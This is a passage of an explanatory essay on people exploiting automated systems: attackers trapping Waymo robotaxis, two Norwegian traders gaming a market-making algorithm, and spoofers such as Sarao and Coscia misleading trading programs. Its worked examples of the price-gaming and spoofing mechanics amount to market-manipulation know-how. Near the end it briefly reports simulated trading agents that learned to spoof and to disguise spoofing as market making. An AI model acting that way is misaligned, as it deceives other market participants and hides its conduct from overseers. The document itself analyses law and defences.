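While the cone protesters chose empty cars, other people have stopped Waymos because somebody was inside. KQED reported that two men stood in front of a woman's Waymo on Mission Street in 2024 and demanded her phone number. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a man who knocked on the window of a Waymo at a red light, waved a knife at the rider and then wandered off. At the time, the outlet could find no report of anyone robbing or violently assaulting a robotaxi passenger.

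The attacks of 2026 were worse. In a six-minute attack that January, a man hammered on the windows of a Waymo taking Doug Fulop and two other passengers home from a night out. He tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The first section used this incident to separate gaming from violence. Fulop called the police and Waymo's support line. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* reports that Waymo would not let him drive the car himself and could not tell it to move with a person standing nearby.

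On May 9, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson in San Francisco's Marina District. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which summarises reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle, records that one man grabbed the bumper and the car stayed still while they climbed on it and smashed its windows. Remote staff declined Watson's request to move the car. He was in the front passenger seat for about ten minutes and could not sound the horn. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

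Watson later asked Waymo for the car's video. Barmann reports that the company refused, saying he had no proper legal justification for the request. The police filed the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

### The Denver egg thrower

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. Since then, a man has been stopping his car in front of Waymo's cars, surrounding them with orange cones and throwing eggs. Waymo counts at least 30 attacks, and one of its investigators reported seven to the police, according to the news report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports seven attacks in October alone.

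Nobody has established his motive. The Corolla is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing service that competes with Waymo, so he may be a driver who fears for his income.

Waymo says it spent about $2,000 on cleaning and had to take the cars out of service for a time. The cleaning comes to about $67 per attack if the sum covers all 30 attacks, or about $290 if it covers only the seven reported ones. Either way, the man probably spends much less, since eggs are cheap and he can reuse the cones if he collects them.

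The district attorney's office declined to bring charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman told the Denver Post. Waymo counts the cleaning and the lost service as damage. The office told Denverite, a local news site, that it was still gathering evidence of damage and would work with the City Attorney on a legal way to make the man stop. On December 3, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating whether the man had committed a crime. The police had photographs, video and the car's registration, but he had not been charged.

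The man's method relies on Waymo's policy after the parked Corolla has stopped the car, when he uses a few light cones to keep it in place while he throws eggs. The Corolla would also hold up a human driver, and he could throw eggs at any car.

### Protest, prank, harassment and sabotage

These episodes exploit much the same weakness for different purposes, and the purpose affects which defences can work.

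| | Apparent aim | Cost to the actor | Who bore most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone protests | influence regulators and the public | a cone from the street | operators and other road users |
| Dead-end bookings | amusement | $5 per person | Waymo and people nearby who wanted a ride |
| Fulop and Watson attacks | threaten riders, damage the car | risk of arrest | the riders |
| Denver attacks | unknown, perhaps to hurt a competitor | eggs and a few cones | Waymo |

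Protesters want publicity, so freeing the car faster reduces the disruption but may not discourage them. A prank loses much of its appeal once somebody else has done it, and a modest fee may be enough to deter the remaining pranksters. Knowing what deters protesters and pranksters does little to help a rider whose attacker is already at the window. In Denver, the main problem is one person who attacks repeatedly, so identifying him is worthwhile even though each attack is minor.

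Some incidents are hard to classify. Late one night around the end of August 2025, men climbed on a Waymo in the Marina District and one jumped off it while a crowd cheered. Wang (2025) reports in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* that three Waymos stalled at one point. The men probably saw it as a prank, but to a passenger it could have looked much like the start of the attack on Watson.

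### Cameras and the law

San Francisco prosecutors have used footage recorded by robotaxis in vandalism cases. In 2024 the District Attorney charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism for incidents over three days in June, all captured by the cars' cameras (San Francisco District Attorney, 2024). He pleaded not guilty. In August 2025 the office charged another man with four counts (San Francisco District Attorney, *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). In one attack that police attributed to him, a man climbed onto a Waymo with a passenger inside, cracked its windscreen by stamping on it and beat the car with his belt (SFist, *Guy Seen Climbing Atop Waymo and Vandalizing It Charged In Four Separate*, 2025).

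In 20 of those 21 counts, prosecutors alleged damage of more than $400. The Denver man has not caused that much damage, and video of him has not yet led to a charge. Watson's attackers did break windows, but Watson wanted the video and the company held it. Cameras therefore raise the expected penalty mainly when the damage is obvious and the operator wants a prosecution. Attacks continued in 2026, but Waymo was also expanding, so it is unknown whether the San Francisco charges deterred anyone else.

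Waymo has sued people over vandalism before, but to sue in Denver it would first need the man's name, and $2,000 might not cover its legal fees. An order to keep away from the cars would be more useful to the company than the money, and the City Attorney may be able to help it get one.

The San Francisco charges came under California's general vandalism law, which has no special provision for driverless cars. A law against obstructing such cars could deal with the Denver case because prosecutors would not have to prove damage. It would be difficult to draft, because someone who steps off the kerb also obstructs a robotaxi, as does the resident with the cones and the sign. The law would need to require intent to trap the car, perhaps with a heavier penalty when somebody is inside. It would also cover the cone protests, which some legislators may want and others may regard as an attack on dissent.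 With a fine for each obstruction, the total penalty would at least grow with the number of attempts, whereas the Denver man has so far made about 30 without paying anything.

### What remote staff can do

A passenger in trouble can call support from the car or the app. For immediate danger, Waymo tells riders to call 911 or press an emergency button in the app, which prompts support staff to contact the police. None of these steps gets the car moving. Remote staff can advise a car that is stuck, for example at a broken traffic light, but a Waymo representative quoted by Futurism said that they "provide guidance" and that the car always remains in charge of the driving. Waymo can send a human driver to a car that cannot continue, which works when someone has put a cone on an empty car but is far too slow for a passenger under attack.

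Giving remote staff control of the car might not help. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Gazetteer SF that a call-centre worker would probably need more time to understand the situation than the rider had. He suggested that a small, highly skilled crisis team with full control of the car might do better, but thought the industry was not ready for the questions of responsibility this would raise. Letting remote workers steer would also strengthen Senator Ed Markey's objections to the present arrangement, under which some of these workers are overseas. He argues that they may be acting on out-of-date information and that the connection could create cybersecurity weaknesses.

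Waymo could make some improvements that don't require the car to move. It could let riders sound the horn, which Watson wanted to do, and give them footage of any attack on them.

### Whether the car should drive away from an attacker

One argument for letting a robotaxi escape is that a human driver would try to. Gazetteer SF points out that a person at the wheel would look for a way to flee, even if it meant leaving the road, and Koopman compares the driver to a ship's captain, who is responsible for whatever happens on board. There is also a strategic argument. Just as a car that always yields in the crossing game invites people to go first, a car that never leaves while someone is beside it lets an attacker stay as long as he likes. Even a small chance that it would pull away might make some people stand back.

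But a car that moves with people around it can kill them. One of Watson's attackers was holding the bumper, and both climbed on the car, so driving off could have dragged a man or thrown him onto the road. A crowd like the one in the Marina also includes onlookers. Operators presumably remember, too, that Cruise lost its licence after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. An operator that keeps its car still may face bad publicity, but it avoids deliberately running somebody over.

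The car would also have to recognise attacks, which are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 100,000 encounters with a person right beside a stopped car is an attack. A detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 harmless encounters would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack, so a car that drove off at every alarm would nearly always be driving away from someone harmless.

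A call from the rider is much better evidence than a detector's alarm. But once a call can make the car move, people can game it too. A rider late for a flight could falsely report an attack to get the car through a group of slow pedestrians. Somebody would have to check the report while the attack went on, which raises Koopman's problem with speed again.

The Autopian asks whether the legal standards for self-defence can apply to a machine, and argues that society, not companies, should decide how much danger to an attacker is acceptable. For now Waymo decides, and its policy puts the safety of people outside the car first, even if they are attacking it. This policy is easier to defend while passengers' injuries remain slight. The known harm in these two attacks is fear and perhaps one cut, and the attackers might have suffered worse if the cars had driven off. The policy would be much harder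 to defend after an attacker got through a window and seriously hurt someone.

A narrower rule might help in some cases. If a trained person confirmed the attack on camera, the car could creep forward whenever nobody was in front of it or touching it, and speed up once it had some distance. This might have helped Fulop, whose attacker moved from one window to another, so the road ahead may have been clear for part of the six minutes. Watson's car would still have had to stay where it was, because a man was holding the bumper.

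## Two Norwegian day traders against an automated market maker

Two Norwegian day traders made about NOK 400,000 (roughly $75,000 at the time) by trading against a program whose reactions were easy to predict. Day traders try to profit from price swings within a single day. These two placed their orders online from home computers and finished each day owning no shares.

The fullest account of what the two traders did is *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in their case. It calls them A and B, but newspapers named them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They did not know each other, and each found the program's weakness on his own.

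### The program and its flaw

The program belonged to Timber Hill, a company that specialised in automated trading. It worked as a market maker on Oslo Børs, the Norwegian stock exchange. A market maker is a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell. If it buys a share at NOK 99 and sells it at NOK 100, it keeps the one-krone difference, called the spread. Its offers let other people trade at once instead of waiting for somebody who wants the opposite side of the deal.

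Market making matters most for thinly traded shares, which few people buy or sell on any given day. Timber Hill's program usually kept both buy and sell orders in the order book all day for the three thinly traded shares in this case, Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B.

A market maker has good reason to raise both its bid and ask prices after someone buys from it, because it has fewer shares left and the buyer may have information that its prices don't reflect. A purchase of 10,000 shares normally justifies a bigger change than a purchase of 10. But Timber Hill's program moved its prices after a trade of any size, even when the buyer took only some of the shares it was offering.

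The two men noticed this by watching orders and trades, and guessed that a computer was setting the prices. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, as quoted by Information Age. The program's rules were fixed, so it responded the same way even after losing to the same trick dozens of times.

Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reported that police had arrested two men for "cracking" Timber Hill's algorithms. On the facts before the Supreme Court, the men sent ordinary orders to the exchange through their brokers and watched the responses, without cracking anything.

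### A round in three phases

The trader first bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's selling price. The program raised both its buying and selling prices, and he saw from the exchange's confirmation that the seller was Timber Hill. He then bought a series of small lots, each with fewer shares than the program was offering. After each purchase, the program deleted the rest of its offer and posted new, higher prices. Once its buying price was high enough, he sold everything back to it.

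The table shows a round with invented numbers. The program starts by offering to buy at NOK 99.00 and sell at NOK 100.00, and every offer is for 1,000 shares. It moves both prices by NOK 0.50 after every trade, up if somebody bought from it and down if somebody sold to it.

| Phase | The trader's order | Price per share | Program's buying / selling price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buys 1,000 | 100.00 | 99.50 / 100.50 |
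| 2 | buys 100, ten times | from 100.50 up to 105.00 | 104.50 / 105.50 |
| 3 | sells 1,000 | 104.50 | 104.00 / 105.00 |
| 3 | sells 1,000 | 104.00 | 103.50 / 104.50 |

The trader pays NOK 202,750 for 2,000 shares and sells them for NOK 208,500, a profit of NOK 5,750 before commission. He loses money on the last small lot, but buying it helps raise the price at which he sells the rest. The price falls as he sells, so the second 1,000 shares bring in less than the first. He still makes a profit because ten small purchases push the price up ten steps, while selling 1,000 shares pushes it down only one.

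If the program moved its prices only after somebody had taken all 1,000 shares on offer, the ten small lots would all cost NOK 100.50 per share and together raise the price by a single step. The trader would then sell at NOK 100.00 and 99.50, losing NOK 1,000 on the same orders.

The men sometimes ran a round in reverse, selling a large block, pushing the price down with small sales and then buying the shares back more cheaply.

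The method worked mainly because of the flawed rule, but it also required speed and a thinly traded share. In the example, a stranger who sold the program 100 shares just before the third phase would lower its prices by one step and cost the trader NOK 1,000. The men therefore often finished a round within a few minutes, though they still occasionally lost money.

Prosecutors eventually charged them with 72 such episodes.

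| | B | A |
|---|---|---|
| Charged episodes | 42 | 30 |
| Period | 21 November 2007 to 31 March 2008 | 9 January to 14 March 2008 |
| Gross gain | NOK 243,000 | NOK 156,442 |
| Average gain per episode | about NOK 5,800 | about NOK 5,200 |
| Suspended prison sentence in 2010 | 120 days | 90 days |
| Confiscation ordered in 2010 | NOK 165,000 | NOK 105,000 |

The gains are before the brokers' commissions.

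### Alarms and a trading halt

The exchange's surveillance software, SMARTS, set off automatic alarms several times between December 2007 and March 2008. Surveillance staff discussed the pattern repeatedly and assigned the case its own investigator in February. On 14 March, the head of surveillance halted trading in Odfjell B because of heavy trading and large price swings. The charges against trader B cover a period ending 17 days after the halt.

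*Robotsaken* ("The robot case"), a presentation to Norwegian securities firms (Kjøde, 2010), reports that the exchange examined well over 100 episodes. The same three member firms, presumably Timber Hill and the men's brokers, took part in all of them and accounted for 80 to 90% of the volume in most. It is easier to move the price of a share that hardly anyone else is trading, but also easier to be noticed doing it.

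The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a large Norwegian bank, also noticed the swings in one of the shares and contacted the exchange several times because they were affecting the bank's products.

Timber Hill was also well placed to notice, because its program was on the other side of nearly every charged trade. Its records contained the pattern of small purchases followed by a large sale at a worse price for the company. Timber Hill eventually stopped changing its prices after every trade regardless of volume. The judgment does not date the change, and it is unclear whether the losses, the trading halt or the publicity prompted it.

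A cruder safeguard might have worked even before anyone understood the flaw. Suppose the program in the example could not raise its prices by more than NOK 1.00 without a person's approval. It would reach that limit after the block and one small lot, and a trader who then sold everything would lose NOK 100. The drawback is that whenever real news moves the share, the market maker quotes an outdated price until somebody responds.

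According to AmCham's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing*, Larsen later told the Financial Times that the Swiss bank UBS had forgotten to set a lower limit of this kind on one of its algorithms, and that he had bought some shares cheaply as a result. UBS phoned to ask him to reverse the trade, and he refused.

### Conviction, acquittal and a divided Supreme Court

The exchange sent its findings to Norway's financial regulator, which passed the case on to the police and prosecutors. They brought charges in June 2010 under the ban on market manipulation in the Securities Trading Act. The ban covered trades or orders likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that "secure" a price at an abnormal or artificial level. These rules came from a 2003 EU directive.

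Oslo District Court convicted both men that October. In passages Kjøde quotes, the court reasoned that their trades with Timber Hill had misled the whole market, and that more people might copy the method if it were legal. The exchange had replayed the trades for the court on its surveillance system. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* later reported that the men had been fined, but the money in the judgment is confiscated profit.

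An appeal court acquitted the two traders in October 2011, partly because it reasoned that nobody "secures" a price that lasts only a moment. The Supreme Court rejected that reading, citing a July 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an artificial price need not last for any particular time. In the EU case, a trader had pushed a share's price down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares in that second. The price soon settled at €80.15.

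All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the Norwegian traders' conduct fell within the wording of the ban. Ordinary short-term traders try to profit from price swings, but the small purchases in the second phase were meant to create one. The resulting price came from the program's automatic response, not from normal supply and demand. The wording covered the trades even though they were real and the men could lose money on them. Other investors could see that the orders came through one broker, but not that one person had placed them all.

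The judges disagreed over whether to punish the men. Norwegian criminal law has an unwritten exception for conduct that a statute's wording covers but that the legislature did not mean to criminalise. The Supreme Court of Norway (2012), in its English summary of the case, calls this the "general reservation of unlawfulness". The manipulation ban is so broad that it needs some exception of this kind. Read literally, it could cover an investor who splits a big purchase into small orders to hide how many shares he wants, which is a common and accepted practice.

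In May 2012 the court voted three to two to apply the exception and let the acquittals stand. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, admitted she had doubts. She accepted that the men clearly intended to manipulate the price and had no worthy purpose.

### Whether the traders did harm or good

The disagreement was partly about how much the trades could harm anyone besides Timber Hill. Webster thought they could do very little harm, because the men were small investors and the price soon went back. The court's expert witnesses argued that buying all the shares on offer would have suggested to other traders that the share was too cheap, but that the men usually bought only some of them and so sent no such signal. This seems to conflict with the majority's finding that the trades gave misleading signals. Both can be true if the trades could have misled people but probably misled few.

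Judge Tønder, who wrote the dissent, pointed to DnB NOR's complaints and thought it would be hard to prove whether anyone else had lost money. Tønder also refused to excuse the men for operating on a small scale, since they had done this as a business, dozens of times. The dissent is more convincing on this point. Two strangers found the same flaw within months of each other, so others could have found it too. If a court acquits one trader because his effect is small, it has no obvious way to deal with a hundred such traders.

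Webster also credited the men with openness. They told no lies, and the price rose because of how Timber Hill had programmed its software. Tønder doubted that "full openness" was an apt description. The orders were public, but the men's reason for placing them was not. The experts thought a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would work out what was happening, but Webster herself said that this would take a trained eye.

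The argument that the traders did some good rests on Timber Hill's decision to change its rule. Webster reasoned that removing an inefficiency serves the purpose of securities law, which is to make markets work well. This has some merit, because under the old rule a customer who bought 100 shares raised the price of the next 100 for everyone, even if the program had plenty left to sell at the first price. Genuine investors were better off once that stopped.

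Tønder replied that the men had kept profiting from the flaw until somebody exposed them, when they should have told the regulator and asked whether they could go on. A trader who earns money from a flaw has good reason to keep quiet about it. But if nobody may profit from flaws, few people will look for them, and Timber Hill was not known to be offering a reward. Profits of a few thousand kroner might be a reasonable finder's fee, but the public does not seem to have gained anything from the fortieth round that it had not gained from the first.

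Webster's broadest argument was that a firm may sensibly use an imperfect program, and accept that people who figure it out will sometimes take money from it, if a better program would cost more than those losses. She was uneasy about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a program that a large firm had chosen for its own benefit.

Tønder thought a human dealer who priced shares this way would soon notice the losses and stop. The program could not detect them, so the false prices continued for months. Tønder thought the wrong lay in those prices, and that the poor programming only made them possible.

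Both judges have a point, but about different victims. A firm that saves money by using a crude program has little claim to police protection from the consequences. Timber Hill had also put its program on an exchange to trade with anyone, and the men paid the prices it quoted, so the firm's position was weaker than that of the bank in Kennison's cash-machine case. DnB NOR, however, had no say in the program's design and got none of the savings.

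One way to protect such third parties is to require the operator to take care. Kjøde reported that the exchange had received many questions about whether Timber Hill had such a duty when it let a machine trade. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company, but Kjøde suggested that the exchange's rules for its members might apply. A rule requiring care would deal with the flaw itself, which others could still exploit if only the two traders were punished.

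The majority also relied on the experts and other market professionals, who regarded the method as generally accepted. Tønder found it unclear whether they approved of the method or were only unconcerned because the sums were small, and thought only the regulator could approve a market practice in any case.

### The same trades under today's EU rules

A month after the ruling, the prosecutor asked in a presentation whether it was now open season on robots (Knudsen (2012), in *Robotsaken*). He noted that the majority had been in doubt and that a new EU regulation was coming. That law, the Market Abuse Regulation, has since replaced the 2003 directive and applies in Norway.

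The new definition of market manipulation would almost certainly cover the trades. It still includes misleading signals and artificial prices, and it adds conduct that is likely to produce an artificial price. A 2017 Norwegian government report found that the new definition largely carries over the old one. The report is quoted in *Vedtak om ileggelse av overtredelsesgebyr markedsmanipulasjon* by Finanstilsynet, the financial regulator. Finanstilsynet concludes that the definition does not require an intention to influence the price, though Larsen and Veiby did have that intention.

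The regulation has a written defence for people who had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The regulator must have approved the practice, whatever professionals may think of it. Norway has approved none, according to Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr markedsmanipulasjon*. The men would therefore have to rely on the unwritten exception, as they did in 2012.

Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr* concerns a day trader who moved prices with orders he did not mean to carry out. The regulator said the 2012 acquittal did not help him because that case involved real trades, fell under older rules and concerned a method the market had accepted. The first and last of these reasons would favour Larsen and Veiby. The regulator also argued that the new regulation had widened the definition, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 report.

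Norwegian authorities have nonetheless punished people for real trades under the new rules. In March 2025 the finance ministry upheld a fine of NOK 100,000 against a man who had made 196 tiny purchases of shares in the company Hynion (Finansdepartementet, 2025). He paid NOK 7,644 in commission for shares worth NOK 6,090. The price rose by at least 1% in 124 of the purchases. The ministry concluded that he had no real interest in buying the shares. It upheld the fine even though he said he had not known that the trades were illegal.

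The second phase of a Timber Hill round looks much like the Hynion case, because the trader bought small lots only to raise the price. The Hynion investor, however, already owned 150,000 shares and was not exploiting a program, and his purchases made no sense as trades, whereas Larsen and Veiby usually made a profit. But the ministry is unlikely to accept a profit as a legitimate reason if it depends on a price the trader pushed up himself.

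A second decision by Finansdepartementet (2025) on the same date concerned small purchases of another share by an investor who continued after his broker first contacted him about them. *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon* (Beichmann and Skaane, 2026) describes a decision against a company's largest shareholder, who traded on 202 of 205 days and often pushed up the opening price with real purchases. The shareholder has appealed. In 2023, the Danish regulator warned that many small trades could amount to manipulation, according to Moalem Weitemeyer's *The Danish Financial Supervisory Authority expresses Concern over Small Trades* (2023).

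Finanstilsynet would therefore probably fine Larsen and Veiby today. It can fine an individual up to NOK 43 million or three times the profit, whichever is higher, without going through a criminal court. A criminal conviction is less certain, because the exception that saved the men belongs to Norwegian criminal law, and a court could still apply it to small investors who make real trades against a badly designed program. Tønder argued in dissent that Norway must not be more lenient than the rest of the European market. That objection would carry more weight now, though, because the rules Norway shares with that market are a regulation that applies directly as Norwegian law.

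## False orders that mislead trading algorithms

Larsen and Veiby moved Timber Hill's prices with real purchases, but a spoofer moves prices with orders that he intends to cancel. He targets programs that use the order book to predict prices. When far more contracts are on offer than buyers want, the price will probably fall, so such a program lowers the prices at which it will trade. It can't identify the orders that a spoofer plans to cancel.

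### How false orders move a price

In a small invented order book, sellers offer 100 contracts at each price from $100 to $104, and buyers want 100 at each price from $95 to $99. The trading programs in this market lower all their prices by $1 when sellers offer at least twice as many contracts as buyers want. They raise their prices by $1 in the opposite case and return them to normal when the imbalance disappears.

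| Spoofer's action | Contracts waiting to buy / sell | Best buying / selling price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 500 / 500 | $99 / $100 |
| offers 400 at $103 and 400 at $104 | 500 / 1,300 | $98 / $99 |
| buys 50 at $99 | 500 / 1,250 | $98 / $99 |
| cancels his 800 offers | 500 / 450 | $99 / $100 |
| bids for 400 at $96 and 400 at $95 | 1,300 / 450 | $100 / $101 |
| sells 50 at $100 | 1,250 / 450 | $100 / $101 |
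| cancels his 800 bids | 450 / 450 | $99 / $100 |

The spoofer makes $50. Without the false orders, he would have lost $50 by buying at $100 and selling at $99. He traded 50 contracts in each direction and displayed 1,600 that he never wanted to trade.

The trader's main risk is that somebody accepts a false order. When he first offers contracts at $103, buyers must take 300 cheaper ones before reaching his, which normally gives him time to cancel. But if real news sends the price up sharply, he may sell 800 contracts just before they become more valuable.

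### Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in west London, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He bought and sold E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, gives the fullest account of Sarao's methods in its *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). Sarao admitted the order's findings in a settlement, so nobody tested them at trial.

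The CME's screens showed the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices, and combined all the orders at each price. Other traders could see that a large number of contracts were for sale, but not that one man had offered most of them. Many of these traders used programs that looked for this kind of imbalance between buy and sell orders.

Sarao used an off-the-shelf trading platform and had programmers adapt it. In early 2009 he complained to one of them that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time", meaning people were trading with his false orders, which cost him money. He also wanted to vary the size of the orders so that nobody would recognise them. That June he asked a programmer at the platform's vendor for a "cancel if close" function, and for orders that would vanish as soon as anyone traded with part of them.

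The program he used most placed four to six very large sell orders, usually starting three or four ticks above the lowest price any seller was asking. A tick is the smallest amount a price can move, worth $12.50 on one E-mini contract. Whenever the market moved, the program moved all the orders with it, typically within half a second. Together, the orders averaged about 2,000 contracts, with a face value of $129 million. Only 90 of the program's 19,888 orders traded, even in part.

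The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) divides Sarao's admitted profits by method:

| Method | How he avoided trading | Times used | Profit | Profit per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered sell orders (program) | kept them several ticks from the best price | 3,653 | $9.67m | $2,650 |
| Back of the queue (program) | added one contract whenever others joined the queue at that price, which sent his order behind theirs | 758 | $1.32m | $1,740 |
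| 2,000-contract orders (by hand) | usually cancelled within two seconds | 802 | $1.88m | $2,350 |

Sarao's profit per use was small compared with the size of his false orders. He would make $2,650 by trading about 210 contracts at a price one tick better, and the CFTC found that the price fell by slightly more than one tick on average while the layering program was running. He became rich from spoofing because he did it thousands of times. The 2,000-contract orders, the largest the exchange accepted, needed no special software.

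In May 2014 the British financial regulator sent Sarao a questionnaire on behalf of the CFTC. He replied that he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market. US prosecutors charged him in 2015 with 22 counts carrying a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In the civil settlement he agreed to give up his $12.87 million profit, pay a penalty of twice that amount and never trade futures in the US again.

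Those payments total three times the profit, so spoofing would still be profitable on average if the chance of having to pay were below one in three. Prison might be a stronger deterrent, but Sarao spent only four months in a London jail after his arrest. In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall added a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for no further custody, citing his help in building cases against other traders and his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome.

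### Michael Coscia and the ban on spoofing

The US banned spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which made the intent to cancel an order part of the offence. Michael Coscia, the founder of a small trading firm, was the first person convicted under the ban, according to Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* (2017).

Coscia had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write two simple programs. The programs placed a small order that Coscia wanted to fill and much larger orders on the other side of the market. They cancelled the large orders after a set time, or sooner if the small order filled or somebody traded with part of a large one. According to a case summary by Midpage, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders in about ten weeks of 2011 and earned about $1.4 million, or roughly $3 per large order.

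Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could have accepted them while they were in the book and some traders did, and that cancelling orders is common (Law360, 2017). The appeal court answered that an honest trader cancels because something has happened since he placed the order, whereas a spoofer already intends to cancel when he places it. Park helped to prove that intention by testifying that Coscia wanted the program to act "[l]ike a decoy" (Willkie, *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*, 2017). The court upheld Coscia's conviction and his three-year sentence, which was much longer than Sarao's even though Coscia made only about a ninth as much profit.

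Both men knew markets well. Sarao had the fifth-highest trading volume in E-minis on 4 May 2010 and made $876,823 that day. They count as low-skill here only because they paid others to do the programming and did not need to break into anything or know machine learning.

The ban relies heavily on intent, which may be hard to prove when a learning system places the orders. Sarao described his plans in emails, and Coscia explained his to Park, but the owner of a learning system might have written only an instruction to make money. Byrd's profit-seeking agent learned to spoof without anyone asking it to, and *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulated trader that learned to disguise its spoofing as market making.

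### Surveillance and limits on cancelled orders

An exchange knows which account placed each order, so it can see patterns that other traders can't. Spoofing is still hard to recognise because so much honest trading looks similar. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that traders cancel 95% of the orders they leave waiting on Nasdaq, and that half of all orders last less than a second. The paper also notes that researchers lack the labelled examples of spoofing needed to train a reliable detector.

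Another approach is an order-to-trade limit, which caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations a trader may send for each trade. On 6 May 2010, Sarao's layering program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. At more than 1,000 changes per contract, the program would have exceeded almost any limit applied to it alone. But a limit on his whole account might have missed him on a busy day. He traded 130,030 contracts in all on 4 May, and at that volume 81,000 changes would be fewer than one per contract.

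A limit on messages would also miss the 2,000-contract orders, because each required only two messages, one to place it and one to cancel it. Comparing order sizes would reveal a ratio of about 11 to 1, since the real order placed alongside each false one averaged about 185 contracts. In a 2025 case, the CFTC alleged that a Colorado trader's false orders contained five times as many contracts as his real ones (Banares (2025), in *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*). Neither ratio stands out in a market like Nasdaq, where about 19 orders are cancelled for each one that trades.

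A fee for cancelling orders would make each attempt to mislead algorithms more expensive. A charge of a little over $3 on each large order would have taken all of Coscia's profit. Sarao earned about $486 per layered order, so the same fee would have mattered to him only if it also applied to changing orders. His changes on 6 May would then have cost him about $243,000. Market makers constantly change their orders too, and might respond to the fee by placing fewer. Wang and colleagues also report the objection that such fees could slow a market's recovery from a crash.

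The Colorado trader, Brett Falloon, spoofed E-minis and similar contracts between May and December 2022, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2025). The CFTC settled the case in September 2025, nearly three years after his last false order. He and his company must pay $200,000 between them, and he may not trade futures for a year. Enforcement this slow can deter spoofers, but it seldom stops them while they are still placing false orders.

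### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fall in US share prices erased about $1 trillion of market value within minutes before prices rebounded. The CFTC and the SEC, the US regulator of stock markets, published their official explanation in a joint report that autumn. The report's account begins with an investment fund that wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. It does not blame a spoofer.

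The fund sold through a program. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that each minute the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule makes sense only if heavy trading means many willing buyers. That afternoon, high-speed traders at first bought what the program sold, then tried to sell the contracts and ended up passing them back and forth among themselves. If 100,000 contracts had changed hands in one minute, the program would have sold 9,000 in the next. If the high-speed traders had then doubled the volume by trading with one another, it would have sold 18,000, even though there were no new buyers. The E-mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. New York time.

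Sarao was first publicly linked to the crash in 2015. The CFTC found that he ran his layering program continuously on the day of the crash from 12:17 until 2:40 p.m., New York time. By the end, the program was displaying sell orders for 3,600 contracts, almost equal to the total of all buy orders in the book. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also placed 135 other large sell orders by hand and cancelled 132 of them before anyone traded against them. The CFTC concluded that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and that imbalances of this kind had helped to cause the crash.

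Wang and colleagues note that later research has cast doubt on Sarao's causal role in the Flash Crash, and BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* calls his share of the blame a matter of considerable debate. The CFTC's own findings give good reasons for doubt. Sarao switched off the layering program a minute before the steepest part of the fall. He also used it thousands of times on other days, when the price typically dropped by about one tick, whereas a 3% fall was more than 100 ticks.

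He may still have contributed to the crash. His false orders may have driven buyers away during the two hours before it, and those buyers may not have returned as soon as he cancelled. He also continued to place orders by hand after prices began to fall. He most likely made a fragile market somewhat more fragile, and the fund's program would probably have caused serious trouble without him. His guilty plea does little to settle how much he contributed, because he would have been guilty of spoofing even without a crash.

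### The five-second pause

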